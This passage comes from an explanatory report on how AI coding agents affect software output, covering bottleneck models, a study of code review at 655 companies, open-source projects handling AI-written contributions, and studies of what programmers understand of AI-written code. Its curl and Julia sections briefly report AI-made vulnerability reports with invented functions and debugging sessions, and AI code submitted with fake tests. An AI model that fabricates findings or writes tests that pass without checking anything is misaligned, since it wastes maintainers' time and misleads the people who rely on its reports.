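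The effect on releases also differed by tool, at 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for Codex and for Copilot's interactive agent. A count of releases also doesn't show how much is in each one. A project that publishes every month may keep that schedule and put more into each version.

### More apps, but no more use

If AI had greatly increased the supply of useful software, people should be using more new software. Demirer and colleagues looked for this in app stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. New apps on Google's Android store fell for a long time, reaching about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and have since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

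Use of the new apps didn't rise with their number. For each month's new apps, the economists added up the ratings or downloads from the first three months after launch. The totals were flat on the iPhone and Android stores and kept falling on Chrome's. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Many of the extra apps may not be very good. People also have limited time to find and try new apps, so even good ones could go unnoticed when twice as many appear. The data can't separate these explanations, and three months may be too short for a good app to find its audience. Either way, faster code review wouldn't solve the shortage of attention among app users.

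### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which software passes through the six stages in the table. Each stage after the first combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as reviewing a pull request or deciding what goes into a release. How much of a gain carries over to the next stage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels, so the scarcer one limits output. At 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

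The economists' estimate is 0.25, which is close to the steering-wheel case. Economists call this a weak-link process because speeding up the strong steps does little if a weak step doesn't improve.

A simplified example shows how strict the limit is. Take a single stage where the two inputs have equal weight. (The paper's own calibration uses other weights, so this is only an illustration.) X is the amount of AI output, H is human effort, and Y is what comes out:

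Y = (0.5X^-3 + 0.5H^-3)^(-1/3)

The exponent -3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. Everything starts at 1. If H stays at 1 while X grows, the result is:

| AI output X | Final output Y | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 21% |
| 3 | 1.24 | 24% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 26% |
| unlimited | 1.26 | 26% |

As X grows, X^-3 shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(-1/3), or about 1.26. Even unlimited AI output therefore raises final output by only 26%, and the first doubling brings most of that gain. Once AI output is unlimited, only more human effort can raise final output further, and 10% more effort gives 10% more output.

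The paper's calibration gives the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75 and human effort a weight of 0.25. With these weights, unlimited input would raise a single stage's output by up to 59%. But code has to pass through five such stages to become a release, and each stage reduces the gain. Applying the formula five times limits the increase in releases to just under 10%, however much code the first stage produces. For autocomplete, the model predicts 54% more files, 30% more commits and 9% more releases. The measured gains were 51%, 36% and 10%.

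That good fit is less impressive than it looks, because the economists chose two numbers to match five data points. They also assumed that these numbers were the same at every stage, and they call the results suggestive. The estimate of 0.25 comes entirely from data on autocomplete in 2022. They couldn't estimate it separately for agents, which help at several stages at once. The 0.25 shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of software, or the 26% as a forecast.

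### What would break the limit

The 26% limit holds only while human effort stays fixed and AI output is a poor substitute for it. If programmers spend less time writing code, they can spend more time reviewing it, which raises H. Better tools for reading code changes would also raise H without anyone working longer.

AI can also help at later stages. If interactive agents only wrote code, the model would predict releases to rise by less than 10%. The measured gain was 20%, which suggests that these agents already do some of the later work, such as summarising changes for a reviewer. A small improvement close to the release can be worth more than a very large one at the start, because its effect has fewer stages left to pass through.

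The limit also rises quickly with the elasticity. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 would allow output to double, 0.75 would allow it to grow eightfold, and 1 would remove the limit. The elasticity would rise if AI-written code needed little human checking, either because the code was better or because something else checked it. If AI took over every stage completely, human effort would no longer limit output.

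Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises making teams smaller and moving resources to the late stages. Demirer expects AI to clear bottlenecks unless they depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Code review often depends on such knowledge, so it may be one of the harder bottlenecks to clear.

The gains may be much larger at an AI company. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Merged code has passed whatever review Anthropic requires, so it is a better basis for the estimate than all the code that agents write. But the calculation assumes that each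 line is as good and as concise as before 2025. If agents' code is wordier, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

### What happened at 655 companies

Demirer and colleagues inferred a human bottleneck from the way the gains shrink, whereas Chen and Stratton could observe the queue of waiting work directly. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, and include pull requests, calendars and Jira, where teams list tasks and mark them as resolved. The revised version of their paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, is dated 14 November 2026 and uses 445 million work events from January 2021 to August 2026. The software writer Chris Woodruff summarises the paper in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

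According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, Chen and Stratton used GitHub activity and direct measurements of AI use to date when each company adopted agents. They then compared companies that adopted at different times, a method called difference-in-differences. If one company starts using agents in March and another in September, researchers can use the second to estimate what would probably have happened at the first between those months without agents. This only works if the two would otherwise have developed alike. It also gets harder as fewer companies remain without agents, and 95% of the companies had adopted them by March 2026.

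According to Woodruff, these were the changes after a company adopted agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

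The increase in resolved issues is borderline statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper, with data to March 2026, found no significant increase. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that version's figures as 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The results may differ because agents improved in the later months or companies got better at using them, but the sample of companies also changed.

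More changes are arriving and each takes longer to approve, so the queue grows by a larger percentage than either increase alone. Suppose a company gets 10 pull requests a day and approves each after 7 days on average. It then has about 70 waiting at any time. With 35.7% more arriving and a 56.1% longer wait, it has about 148. Unfinished changes can conflict with each other, so a queue twice as long makes the work harder as well as slower.

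The labour figures are more encouraging. Review labour rose by 43.4% and lines of code by 44%, so on average companies spent about as much review effort on each line as before. They handled the extra code mostly by spending more hours on review, though they also let the queue grow. Pull requests had only about 6% more lines each, whereas at Meta the lines per change doubled.

This can be true even though many developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues reported reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted. Reviewers who spend the same time per line understand less when the author can't explain the change. The average can also include companies where review got worse.

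In the earlier version of the study, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled. This may be because agents' code needs more correction, but reviewers would also send back more changes if they no longer trusted their colleagues' work. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submission to merge rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. That is far longer than the few hours Google's reviewers typically took in 2016, and most of that time is presumably spent waiting.

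Code review may not account for all of the missing output. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of the research, suggested that engineers may use the time they save to test more thoroughly or clean up old code, and that companies may be giving AI mostly low-risk work. Requirements and design decisions can also delay a feature. Jellyfish has a financial interest because it sells tools for finding such delays, but its suggestions are reasonable. Splitting one task across several small pull requests would also raise the number of pull requests without resolving more issues.

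### Who does the reviewing

People still do most code review. About 79% of the companies had adopted AI review tools, but AI wrote only 23% of review comments in the data to March 2026. In the revised paper, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code.

A company can't easily fix this kind of shortage by hiring. A new engineer can start writing code with an agent on the first day, but needs months to become a good reviewer of an unfamiliar system. Woodruff argues that review capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of the software. Reviewers have mostly learned code by working on it, and labour spent on coding fell by more than a fifth. If reviewing teaches them less than writing did, the supply of qualified reviewers could eventually shrink while the need for them grows.

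Bug reports per developer didn't rise significantly after adoption, and the estimate was slightly negative. Since there were a third more pull requests, reported bugs per change fell. Woodruff had written that most teams respond to AI by approving changes without real scrutiny and that their software breaks more often, but withdrew both claims after reading the paper. Woodruff now sees the slower reviews as a sign that review is working as a safeguard under heavy load.

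That is a fair reading of the averages, but it relies on the bug count, which misses any fault that nobody has noticed or reported. The companies also pay for a product that monitors their engineering, so they may be better run than most. Chen and Stratton also interviewed 21 people. One engineer described outages from AI-generated commits, after which the company began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code.

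### Two scenarios for 2031

Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%. These increases are equivalent to compound growth of about 10% and 35% a year, respectively.

Both scenarios assume that coding keeps getting faster, but they differ in what happens to review. The slow scenario levels off because it reaches the same weak-link limit, after a few years instead of at once. The fast scenario depends on more than faster review, because design, testing or customers' willingness to adopt new software could become the next bottleneck. Neither figure is a prediction, but the gap between them is a guide to the possible value of faster review.

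The slow scenario may well be too pessimistic. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Chen and Stratton themselves expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI-written code improves enough to need less manual review, although their data to March showed no sign of this yet.

The fast scenario tempts companies to speed up approval without careful review, as Woodruff describes. A company can speed up review with smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand a diff. It can also approve more changes automatically, or set a target for the time to merge and leave people to meet it. Approval times fall either way, and the company may not learn for months whether anyone was still reading the code.

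### How far the two studies agree

Developers using interactive agents on GitHub produced 741% more lines of code, compared with 44% more at the companies. Much of the difference comes from how the studies were designed. Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who had started using a tool, while Chen and Stratton counted a whole company as an adopter, including employees who rarely used an agent. The GitHub figures also give a hobbyist with one commit a week the same weight as a full-time professional, and hobbyists gained the most.

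The two studies complement each other. Demirer and colleagues could compare adopters with people from a year when agents barely existed, while Chen and Stratton increasingly had to compare adopters with other adopters. But Chen and Stratton have more direct evidence on review, and the companies they studied are more like the places where most commercial software is written. Someone working alone on a public project can often merge code without anyone's approval, so waiting for approval can't explain all of the shrinking gains on GitHub. Neither study randomised who got the tools, so a company or developer with ambitious plans might have adopted agents because of those plans. Still, the studies used different data and different measures of finished work, and both found that most of the extra code didn't produce a matching increase in output.

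Neither study measures software quality directly. Demirer and colleagues have ratings and downloads, which also depend on marketing and luck, and Chen and Stratton have bug reports. Neither has systematic records of outages, so these data wouldn't show whether a company that resolved 14% more issues then lost all the benefit in one bad failure.

They also can't show whether the reviewers understood what they approved. Longer reviews with more comments could equally mean that people are reading carefully and catching more mistakes, or that they are struggling to work out what the changes do.

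## Open-source projects that receive AI-written contributions

A company that adopts coding agents can ask its engineers to spend more hours on review, as the companies in Chen and Stratton's study did, but open-source projects rarely can. Anyone may send them a change or report a bug, and the maintainers who have to read it all are often volunteers.

### Cheap to send, slow to read

Before AI, writing a plausible change to an unfamiliar program could take days, which put off most people who weren't serious. Agents now do most of that work, but the maintainer still has to figure out what the change does, whether it is correct, and who will look after it.

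Suppose a project pays $500 for each report of a genuine security flaw, and each report has a 4% chance of being genuine. A report then earns its sender $20 on average, which is poor pay for two days' work but good pay for ten minutes with an AI tool. If a maintainer needs two hours to check each report, the project spends an average of 50 hours for every genuine one. This can happen even if every sender is honest, as long as they ignore the time maintainers spend checking.

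*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analyses 1,154 posts by developers on Reddit and Hacker News. It describes the strain of reviewing AI-written code as a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals gain by overusing a shared resource while the damage falls on everyone. Here the resource is reviewers' time. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. A reviewer complained that colleagues used review comments as their next AI prompts, leaving the reviewer to do the thinking. Posters often blamed incentives that reward quantity, such as bounty payments and GitHub's public activity charts.

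The researchers found the posts by searching for "AI slop", a name for low-quality AI output, and excluded a thread about successful uses of AI. So the study is a good record of what annoyed developers complain about, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Many of the posts are also about workplaces, where a manager could step in. The pasture comparison is imperfect too, because a maintainer can refuse a contribution, though refusing one fairly usually means reading at least some of it.

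### OCaml's 13,000-line pull request

In November 2025 the maintainers of the programming language OCaml received a pull request of about 13,000 lines from the developer Joel Reymont. It made the compiler add debugging information to finished programs so that programmers could pause and inspect them. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, Reymont supervised Claude Code for several days and wrote none of the code. The feature seems to have been useful. The announcement, *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, reports that programmers could stop at a chosen source line and read the values of variables, though some kinds of data still displayed incorrectly.

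The maintainers declined the change. 21CTO reports that their reasons were copyright, a lack of people to review it, and a poor fit with the project's practices. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 43 hours to read the change. A reviewer who spent 3.2 hours a week on reviews, the average for Google's developers in 2016, would finish in about three months.

Reymont also couldn't give the explanations that normally make a large change easier to review. A note by the developer joshua stein (2025) quotes Reymont's answer about one of the AI's choices: "AI decided to do so and I didn't question it." This is a particular problem for copyright, because a maintainer needs to know where the code came from and may have only the submitter to ask.

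The same week, Reymont sent a 22,000-line pull request to a package for another language, Julia. In the discussion, *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, another developer gave three reasons for refusing anything of that size: reviewing it would take too much time, the developer could no longer maintain the package afterwards, and nobody should lend their credibility to code they don't know. The second reason, which echoes Naur, would apply even if every line were correct.

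Reymont replied that debugging information can't be added piece by piece. He may be right that half of such a feature is useless, and accepting only small changes will sometimes keep out good work. But the developer had already suggested a fork, a separate copy of the project that the person who wants the feature would maintain. The Julia maintainer closed the pull request as slop, complaining of unreviewed code with fake tests, and invited Reymont to send small, separate changes that he had read and understood.

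### curl's bug bounty and what came after it

curl is a tool for transferring data, with many billions of installations. It used to pay people who reported genuine security flaws, through a platform called HackerOne. During 2025 the project received more and more reports that AI had largely made up. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, dissects one in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The faulty function that it named did not exist, the crash didn't happen, and the debugging session was invented. In January 2026 seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

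Stenberg had already tried several deterrents, according to a report on one of his talks by LWN, a news site for Linux developers. A form asked people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Users could be banned, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. On 1 February curl ended the bounty.

In March curl returned to HackerOne after finding GitHub inadequate for receiving reports. By then the false reports had almost vanished, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and 15–16% of reports were genuine vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen (*New problem*) that the main cause was better AI tools. The end of the bounty is probably not the main explanation, because many other projects saw the same improvement, including ones that don't use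 HackerOne.

Reports to curl became more frequent as they improved, so the work of handling them did not shrink. The project received one every 50 hours on average in 2025 and one a day by April 2026, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. About 30% described ordinary bugs, so a month's 30 reports would contain about 5 vulnerabilities, 9 ordinary bugs and 16 that were neither. Assessing a report takes hours to days, according to Stenberg's slides, and higher-quality reports take longer, though the fix itself is usually quick.

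In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects the advice that maintainers ignore anything written with AI, because the flaws reported to curl are real and ignoring them would leave its users exposed. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the preceding months involved AI to some extent. Nearly all were accurate, but they ran to hundreds of lines and were often repetitive. AI, like human reporters, also remains poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

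Stenberg wrote in the newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026) that about ten reports a day arrived over a weekend in October and for several days after it. At two hours each, that is about 20 hours of work a day for a small security team whose members already give up evenings and weekends. The team decided to handle all reports of low and medium severity in public from October 26. Maintainers normally keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, but secrecy limits who can help and protects less than it used to. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, told Elektroniktidningen that secrecy is pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find again the next day.

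On 5 November curl received an email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the service rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low, and also reported 23 ordinary bugs. Each finding came with a way to reproduce it, and many came with a suggested fix. These reduce the work of review, and curl's users benefit from every real flaw the project repairs before an attacker finds it. Somebody still has to decide whether each of the 45 is real, how serious it is, and whether any suggested fix is right.

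### How often people review agents' pull requests

OCaml and curl are unusually prominent projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines a wider sample of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, drawn from GitHub projects that at least 100 users had starred.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
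| None | 20,621 | 61.4% | – |
| By agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| By both | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |

The first two rows add up to 84%, so a person visibly took part in only 15.9% of the pull requests. People may have read some of the others too. Duma and colleagues had no way to detect silent reading, so they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. A pull request would appear in the first row even if a maintainer studied every line and approved it without writing anything.

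AI authorship may not be the main reason the figure is so low, either. In the projects where the researchers could compare agents with humans, people visibly took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of humans'. In the remaining projects, the counts imply about 10% for agents, so the rate differs much more between the two groups of projects than between agents and humans.

About 26% of human comments on AI agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. Most of the rest were in a category that includes detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "looks good to me", so a human comment is weak evidence that someone read the code carefully.

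Review rates may also have changed quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged pull requests. Among these, the share of agents' changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly the human level of 14% in early 2026. Duma and colleagues found no visible human reviewer on 69% of human-written pull requests, so the two studies are measuring different things. Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had assigned the work to the agent. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

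The developer who opens an agent's pull request often already belongs to the project. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) studied review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 43% of the comments on changes made with Claude Code were on pull requests opened by an owner, member or collaborator of the project. The GitHub statistics therefore cover many teams reviewing their own agents' work, as well as maintainers reviewing contributions from strangers.

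### What reviewers ask of an AI-written change

The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also answered matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
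| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, but less likely to accept them as sufficient. Passing tests can be misleading because an agent that misunderstands what the program should do can write the same mistake into both the code and the tests. For human-written changes, 78% of respondents considered the author's track record when deciding how far to trust the code, but an agent's pull request has no comparable author. The experience of the person who prompted the agent is a partial substitute, and 57.5% said they considered it.

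Each AI-written change may now take more effort to review, because reviewers must use their own reasoning in place of evidence that was easy to check. About a fifth of survey respondents said they sometimes rewrite part of an AI-written change to check its logic, compared with 11% for human-written changes. However, the survey didn't measure time, and respondents used about the same number of checks for both.

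Contributors can take on some of the review work before submitting. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 66.5% of respondents wanted the automatic checks to pass before they started reading an AI-written change, 56.9% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for postponing a review, chosen by 64.9%, was a vague or generic AI-written description.

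Reviewers also supply knowledge that the contributor lacks. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change, such as a function the contributor could have reused. Farrag's method misses many of these comments, so the true share is probably higher. Such comments are more common in larger projects. The pattern is similar for human authors, so it isn't clear that agents need more of this help than people do.

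People may not review AI-written changes as strictly as they say. The survey always asked about human-written changes first, which may have prompted respondents to report a difference. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. If that holds in real projects, reviewers who sincerely say they distrust AI-written code could still accept a large, incorrect AI-written change.

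### Rules for contributors

Few projects ban AI outright. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement, and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Projects can easily require contributors to disclose their use of AI, but the rule is hard to enforce. It failed at curl, where people seeking a reward had a reason to hide that they had used AI. Ordinary contributors may be more honest, since most policies would allow their contributions anyway. The same paper cites work by another Chen and colleagues, who found more disclosure and richer discussion in projects with explicit AI policies, but those projects may already have had more engaged maintainers. Disclosure also doesn't reduce the amount of code reviewers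 have to read, because they learn which contributions to be suspicious of but not whether anyone has checked the code.

Projects can directly protect reviewers' time by limiting the size or number of pull requests. A developer quoted by Baltes and colleagues described a team that refuses to review pull requests of 500 lines or more. In October 2026 curl cut the number of pull requests that one contributor may have open to two, after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes. Stenberg suspected that some contributors sent long AI-written explanations because they didn't understand their own changes. The limit applies whether or not someone used AI, so curl doesn't have to detect AI use or rely on contributors to be honest about it. But it doesn't cap the total, so fifty newcomers could still have a hundred pull requests open, and a determined person could get around it by using several accounts.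 The limit is too recent for anyone to know how well it works.

Under a vouching rule, a newcomer may submit code only after an established contributor has endorsed them. The endorsement would partly make up for the newcomer's missing track record, and the rule would make mass submissions from new accounts much harder. It would also favour people who already know someone in the project, and established contributors would have to spend time vetting newcomers.

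Projects can refuse all unsolicited changes, as one respondent in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* proposed. They might lose little code by doing so. The paper cites a study of popular GitHub projects by Pinto and colleagues, written before coding agents, in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. But maintainers usually start by contributing a small change, and a volunteer project that can't replace its maintainers will have even less capacity for review.

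Newcomers may already be finding it harder to get their contributions accepted. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 projects and found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than they would have expected without AI-generated contributions. Worse submissions could explain this just as well as stricter maintainers. The loss is more serious if maintainers are turning away people who would have learned from a review. Over a quarter of the respondents who explained how their communication had changed said it had become blunter, with less teaching, when a change looked AI-written.

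*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) looks for a solution in the work of Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can often preserve a shared resource if they agree on their own rules for using it. Most of the surveyed reviewers seem to want rules of that kind. If an unknown newcomer submitted a change that looked AI-written, 55.6% would first ask the person to show that they understood it, while only 12.6% would close it because it looked like unedited AI output. An active GitHub profile strongly influenced 23.4% of reviewers, and a professional response to the first round of feedback influenced 82.4%. Maintainers have to write that feedback, so even this fairer rule takes some of their time for every newcomer they let in.

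## What programmers understand of code that AI wrote

Maintainers who ask a newcomer to explain a change expect people to know the code they submit. This used to be a fairly safe assumption because people had written that code themselves. Several experiments in 2026 measured how much people still learn about the code when AI writes it.

### Anthropic's trial with an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial for Anthropic with 52 programmers. All had used the programming language Python for more than a year, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a database.

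Participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. One was a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the other was a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on reading code, debugging, and the concepts behind Trio.

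The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. (Anthropic gives the second average as 67% in its summary.) If AI made no difference, a gap that large would turn up in about one trial in a hundred. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference small enough to be chance, though four people ran out of time, all in the group without AI.

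The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more practice at debugging. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and many of the extra errors came from misusing Trio in ways that the quiz asked about. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap. If it holds up, learners who use AI fall furthest behind in debugging, which they would need to catch an AI's mistakes.

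Some participants saved little time because they spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. A modern agent needs less instruction, so it would probably save more time. Shen and Tamkin expect it to reduce learning further.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
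|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the code to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Shen and Tamkin randomised only who had the assistant, and the participants chose how to use it, so these averages don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it good questions. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming well may have been more likely to ask about concepts, and would have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone else may have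 kept pasting errors into the chat because they were lost. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies the same limit in other trials of AI and learning, which randomise the tool but not how people think while using it.

The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning some participants to ask for explanations and others to ask only for code. Extra effort alone doesn't seem to raise scores, since people who retyped the AI's code took longer than those who pasted it but scored about the same.

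### From one hour to a large system

The trial is good evidence that a chat assistant reduces what programmers learn in their first hour with a new tool. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, and nobody needed Trio for their job, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last for months or close once people had used the library for real work.

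The trial shows even less about experts who maintain a large system. They usually know the tools already, and need to know how the program's parts fit together and why. They might lose very little by handing a routine change to an agent, because they can fit the result into their existing theory of the program, in Naur's sense. But they might lose a lot over several years, as hundreds of changes they never thought through make that theory out of date. The trial bears more directly on newcomers, who have no such theory yet. Companies will need some of them as reviewers, and Chen and Stratton found that most reviews come from people who already know the code.

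### Storey's student team

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, taught an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software over a semester. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but Storey writes in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) that the deeper problem was that nobody on the team could explain why they made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

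Programmers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts that make code harder to change later. An online shop has technical debt if, for example, its rule for free delivery appears in three files when it should be in one. Anyone who opens those files can find the duplication.

Cognitive debt is a team's loss of understanding of its code. If nobody on the shop's team remembers that the code has three copies of the rule, someone will eventually change one and be surprised when the other two still apply. A team can have cognitive debt even if its code is tidy.

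Storey uses "intent debt" to mean goals and reasons that nobody wrote down. If the rule excludes furniture, neither a new colleague nor an agent can tell from the code whether the exclusion comes from a contract with the delivery company or is a mistake. A team can clean up messy code years later, but it may never recover a reason that everyone has forgotten. Storey thinks AI could reduce technical debt, because agents are good at tidying code and writing tests, but could make the other two kinds build up faster.

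*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand for its present or future work. One person's ignorance is therefore harmless if a colleague has the missing knowledge, and code that nobody will ever need to change creates little debt. The amount of AI use is also a poor measure of this debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that someone can delegate heavily and have little debt if they check the results and can explain them, and that a single critical component that nobody understands can create a large debt.

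Storey's anecdote illustrates the problem clearly but is weak evidence about AI, because it concerns one team of students in a hurry and Storey doesn't say how much of their code AI wrote. Storey also acknowledges that teams lost track of their own software long before coding agents. But experienced programmers describe the same problem with AI-written code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, let agents add whole features to some of his projects and didn't review the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in those projects and could no longer decide confidently what to do next.

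### Why passing tests hide the problem

Code can pass its tests even if the programmer doesn't understand it. That lack of understanding becomes a problem only when somebody has to change the code or find a fault in it. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) found this pattern in the project diaries of 207 students. Some accepted AI-written code without knowing why it worked, delivered the feature, and got stuck when they had to modify it.

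In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers worked with GitHub Copilot. One passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another passed only 31 but explained it well. For the other eight, test performance matched understanding. Good test results may therefore be a reasonable sign that a developer understands the code, but they don't guarantee it.

Storey doubts that people notice when they don't understand something, and cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who accepted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong. Programmers seem to judge themselves better than that when someone asks them directly. In two of the experiments described below, people who rated their own understanding lower also did worse when the researchers tested it. But programmers who know their own gaps don't necessarily know whether anyone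 else on the team can fill them, and the team's ability to change its software safely depends on that.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who knowingly accepted working code before they understood it. Some of them had an AI diagnose and fix bugs, then ran tests to check that existing features still worked. A team can keep working this way as long as the AI can fix the bugs and the tests catch its mistakes.

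Storey suggests signs to look for before a team gets stuck: changes have unexpected effects, people become reluctant to touch parts of the system, newcomers take a long time to become useful despite good documentation, and everyone depends on the one or two colleagues who still know how things work.

### Testing people on their own AI-written code

The Trio experiment tested whether people had learned a tool, but two later experiments tested whether people understood the code they had just produced. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a five-by-five variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited the code directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the program themselves. Afterwards the students answered questions about their own code, seeing only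 the snippets in the questions.

| Question | Agent | Limited chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent users could barely recognise their own code. A maintainer can look the code up, so this is less serious than not knowing what a piece of code is for. But the two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is probably closest to what a maintainer does. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that people can learn how a website behaves without learning its code.

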